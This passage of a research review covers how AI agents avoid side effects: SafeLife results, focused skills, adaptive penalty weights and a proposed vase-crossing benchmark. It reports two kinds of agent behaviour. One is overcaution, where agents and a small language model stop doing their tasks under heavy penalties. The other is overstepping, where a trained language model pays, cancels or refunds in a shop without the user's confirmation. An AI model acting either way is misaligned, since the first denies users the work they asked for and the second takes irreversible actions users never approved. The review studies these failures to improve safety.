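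The last row is the best evidence for the method. When the level changes by itself, a penalty for every difference from the start makes the naive agent wander without doing its task, whereas the attainable utility agent earns more reward than PPO and does less than half the damage. On the three static tasks, the naive penalty closely matches the hidden score and prevents side effects at least as well as attainable utility does.

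The random function gave little benefit on the static tasks. The paper contains two contradictory descriptions of the result for the task with new cells. In one, the result is extremely poor. In the other, the agent gets full reward and causes 48% fewer side effects than PPO.

Several findings suggest that the method is fragile. The agents were tested on the same eight levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, side effects under the default settings were just over half of PPO's, compared with 27.8% in the main comparison. Four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one, although more rewards had helped on small grids, and the researchers could not explain why. At λ = 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

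These results are six years old and come from small networks that each took about eight GPU-hours to train. They show that attainable utility can reduce side effects where nobody can list the states, but not how much of the remaining harm was necessary. The score doesn't allow for necessary harm, and the study doesn't report the least harm an agent could do while completing each level.

### Later work in SafeLife

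*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because its tasks are too complex to solve with a table of values for every state. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated article from the experiment-tracking software company Weights & Biases, tried a range of penalty weights on three tasks.

In the building task, every agent scored worse than one that did nothing, on a score that combined task reward, speed and side effects and weighted side effects heavily. This is compatible with the results of Turner and colleagues, because an agent can do much less damage than PPO and still do enough to outweigh the value of its work. According to the article, a safe agent may have to leave the task half finished, which suggests that an agent could not finish it without causing some harm.

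In the removal task, the exact penalty weight hardly mattered until it reached about 0.35. Above that, the agents soon stopped doing the task, and side effects fell to nearly zero only then. This resembles the crossing example with a reward of 6.5, where no penalty weight makes the careful route best. But in SafeLife, a careful policy may exist that the learning algorithm failed to find.

The navigation task shows such a failure more clearly. Agents could reach the exit through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. They did not reliably learn to use the yellow route at any weight, even though it did almost no lasting harm.

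### Skills that change one thing

An agent can also learn to limit its effects before it has a task. In *Focused Skill Discovery*, Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025) describe the world by separate variables, such as the agent's position and whether it has picked up a hammer. The agent learns skills, short routines that each aim to change one variable. It gets a reward for controlling that variable and a penalty for any other variable that differs between the start and end of the skill. A skill for fetching a hammer should therefore leave the plants intact and bring the agent back to where it started.

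The study added this penalty to three existing methods for learning skills and tested 16 skills per agent on three small grids with slippery moves. The agents stored their values in tables, so the study does not show that the approach works at scale. On a grid with four tools to collect, focused skills explored 2.7 to 5.3 times as efficiently as the originals.

On a second grid, the agent had to gather resources without trampling three plants. A harmless route existed, and agents with focused skills learned to use it even when the task reward did not account for the plants.

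The third grid, MudWorld, is more relevant because the agent can't reach the treasure without getting muddy. It then leaves mud on clean cells until it washes in a puddle. To succeed, it had to collect the treasure and dirty fewer than five cells. Only agents with focused skills succeeded. They failed without a side-effect penalty, and did slightly worse with a very large penalty than with a moderate one.

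MudWorld tests whether an agent can limit harm that it can't avoid entirely. But the test is pass or fail, so an agent that dirties four cells scores the same as one that dirties fewer. Refusing the task also counts as a failure, however many cells the agent would have to dirty to reach the treasure.

The penalty formula undercounts harms that add up. It takes the square root of the sum of squared changes, so breaking three equally weighted vases is penalized only √3, or about 1.73, times as much as breaking one. If a designer subtracted this penalty from the task reward in the crossing example, the top crossing would be best for penalty weights from about 2.7 to 14, compared with 1 to 14 for a fixed penalty per vase.

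### Language models that use tools

For a language model that manages someone's email, a side effect may be a deleted message or an unwanted purchase. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office in which every tool is declared to compute something, read data, make a correctable change, or do something irreversible. The instructions tell the model to propose any irreversible action and wait for the user's confirmation. A program then replays the model's actions and uses the declarations to check whether the model followed this rule.

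Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, made 94 unconfirmed irreversible calls in 498 office tasks. After training on correct examples, it made none. The researchers then tested the model on 547 tasks in an online shop, whose tools did not appear in those examples.

| Version of the model | Office tasks solved | Shop tasks solved | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
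| Before training | 53% | 74% | 7 |
| Trained on correct examples | 99% | 83% | 24 |
| Same, with effects shown in the tool descriptions | 99% | 84% | 19 |
| Same, with examples of declining unsuitable tools | 99% | 74% | 64 |
| Further trained on pairs of good and bad actions | 99% | 67% | 5 |

Training made the model better at shopping but more likely to pay, cancel or refund without asking. Three other small models showed the same pattern, with unconfirmed calls rising from 1, 2 and 2 to 45, 6 and 39. The models had apparently learned to ask before using particular office tools, but this didn't carry over to other irreversible actions. Showing the declared effects helped only a little, and the difference between 24 and 19 may be due to chance.

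After training that included tasks with a missing tool, Falcon3-3B committed no violations in the shop because it did almost nothing. It went from 6.2 calls per shop task to 0.01, and its success rate fell to 17%. An overly large penalty weight has the same effect on a gridworld agent.

Every task had a known safe solution, so the study measures avoidable harm. No task required the model to choose the lesser of two harms. In some tasks, such as when an order had already shipped, the right outcome was to take no irreversible action. The simulated user also confirmed every proposal it recognised, including proposals to act on the wrong item, so asking for confirmation was easier than it would be with a real owner who might refuse.

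### Adjusting the weight during use

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that responds to harm as it happens. It also generalises attainable utility by replacing the auxiliary value functions with arbitrary scores q₁, …, q_N, which could come from people, programs or other models. The penalty for action a in state s is

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

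where a₀ is a cautious baseline action such as doing nothing. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each action it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the violation rate that the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustments. The weight rises after harm and falls slowly when nothing goes wrong. After n actions, the average loss is at most

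α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline action. As n grows, the limit approaches α. The guarantee makes no assumption about which situations arise, but it does assume that the baseline action never causes any loss.

This applies to the crossing example if each errand is one action in a fresh room, the only score is the number of broken vases, and the loss is 1 whenever anything breaks. With α = 0.1, η = 1 and a starting weight of 0, the agent takes the middle crossing twice and then the top crossing fourteen times. The weight is then 14.4, and the agent stays at home until the weight falls below 14. From then on, it takes the top crossing on one errand in ten. Over 1,000 errands, it breaks something on 114, or 11.4%, just within the guaranteed limit of 11.5%.

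The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but someone has to observe the harm and choose α. The timing of the crossings is as arbitrary as the coin toss under a budget, because the agent sets out on every tenth errand regardless of what the parcel is worth. The paper acknowledges that a limit on the long-run rate is a poor safeguard against a rare catastrophe, because a single disaster hardly changes the average.

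When staying put also causes harm, the guarantee no longer applies, and the method can choose badly. In the version with the leaking pipe, staying put breaks two vases, the top crossing breaks one, and the middle crossing breaks three. Both crossings differ from the baseline by one vase, so they get the same penalty, and the agent prefers the middle because it is shorter. It takes the middle crossing on the first 18 errands. The weight then exceeds 16, and the agent stays at home on every later errand. It never takes the top crossing, which breaks the fewest vases.

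A designer could fix this by using the top crossing as the baseline and counting only the vases broken beyond the first. The guarantee would then hold, but the designer would have to identify the least harmful route in advance.

### A test with no harmless route

Most tests of side effects include a harmless way to do the task. In the grid version of a puddle test in *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026), for example, an ordinary agent crosses a frozen area, while agents penalized for variable returns go around it. The danger-signal study of language models also used a box grid with a safe route. Such tests show whether an agent can find a harmless route, but not what it would do without one.

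The few exceptions are small or incomplete. The truck that leaked oil could not keep every animal's path open, but it had to reach the factory however much harm it caused. In the box-pushing tests where every route did some damage, agents trained on strict approval had trouble telling mild harm from severe harm. MudWorld does not reward an agent for doing less harm than the limit allows.

An example from Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans shows why success on ordinary tests may not carry over. A chemical plant can use several reactions, all of which produce waste. If the penalty depends on the mass of the waste, the agent may choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because with a high weight the agent shuts the plant down, and with a lower one it still prefers the poison. A test in which some reaction produced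 no waste would not reveal the problem.

A better test could join 20 copies of the crossing example in a row. In each room, the middle cell holds three vases, the cell on one side holds one, and a wall blocks the other side. The open side varies between rooms. The vases alone have 2⁴⁰ possible conditions, or about a trillion, so an agent could not list the states. But the designer would know without any search that a careful agent breaks 20 vases on the way to the goal, a careless agent breaks 60, and an agent that chooses at random breaks about 40.

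The agent should also be able to refuse the errand, and refusing should sometimes be right. If each vase is worth 5 points to the owner, even the most careful crossing destroys 100 points' worth of vases. The agent should go if the errand is worth 200 points after subtracting the penalty for steps, and refuse if it is worth 50. In some versions, a leak should break vases while the agent stays home, so that refusing is not always harmless.

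Some rooms should replace the three vases with ten paper cups, to catch agents that measure the amount of change instead of the harm. The designer should set the penalty weight using separate practice rooms, without seeing the hidden harm score. The results should list deliveries, refusals and broken vases separately, because a single combined score could hide that an agent broke ten vases and then gave up.
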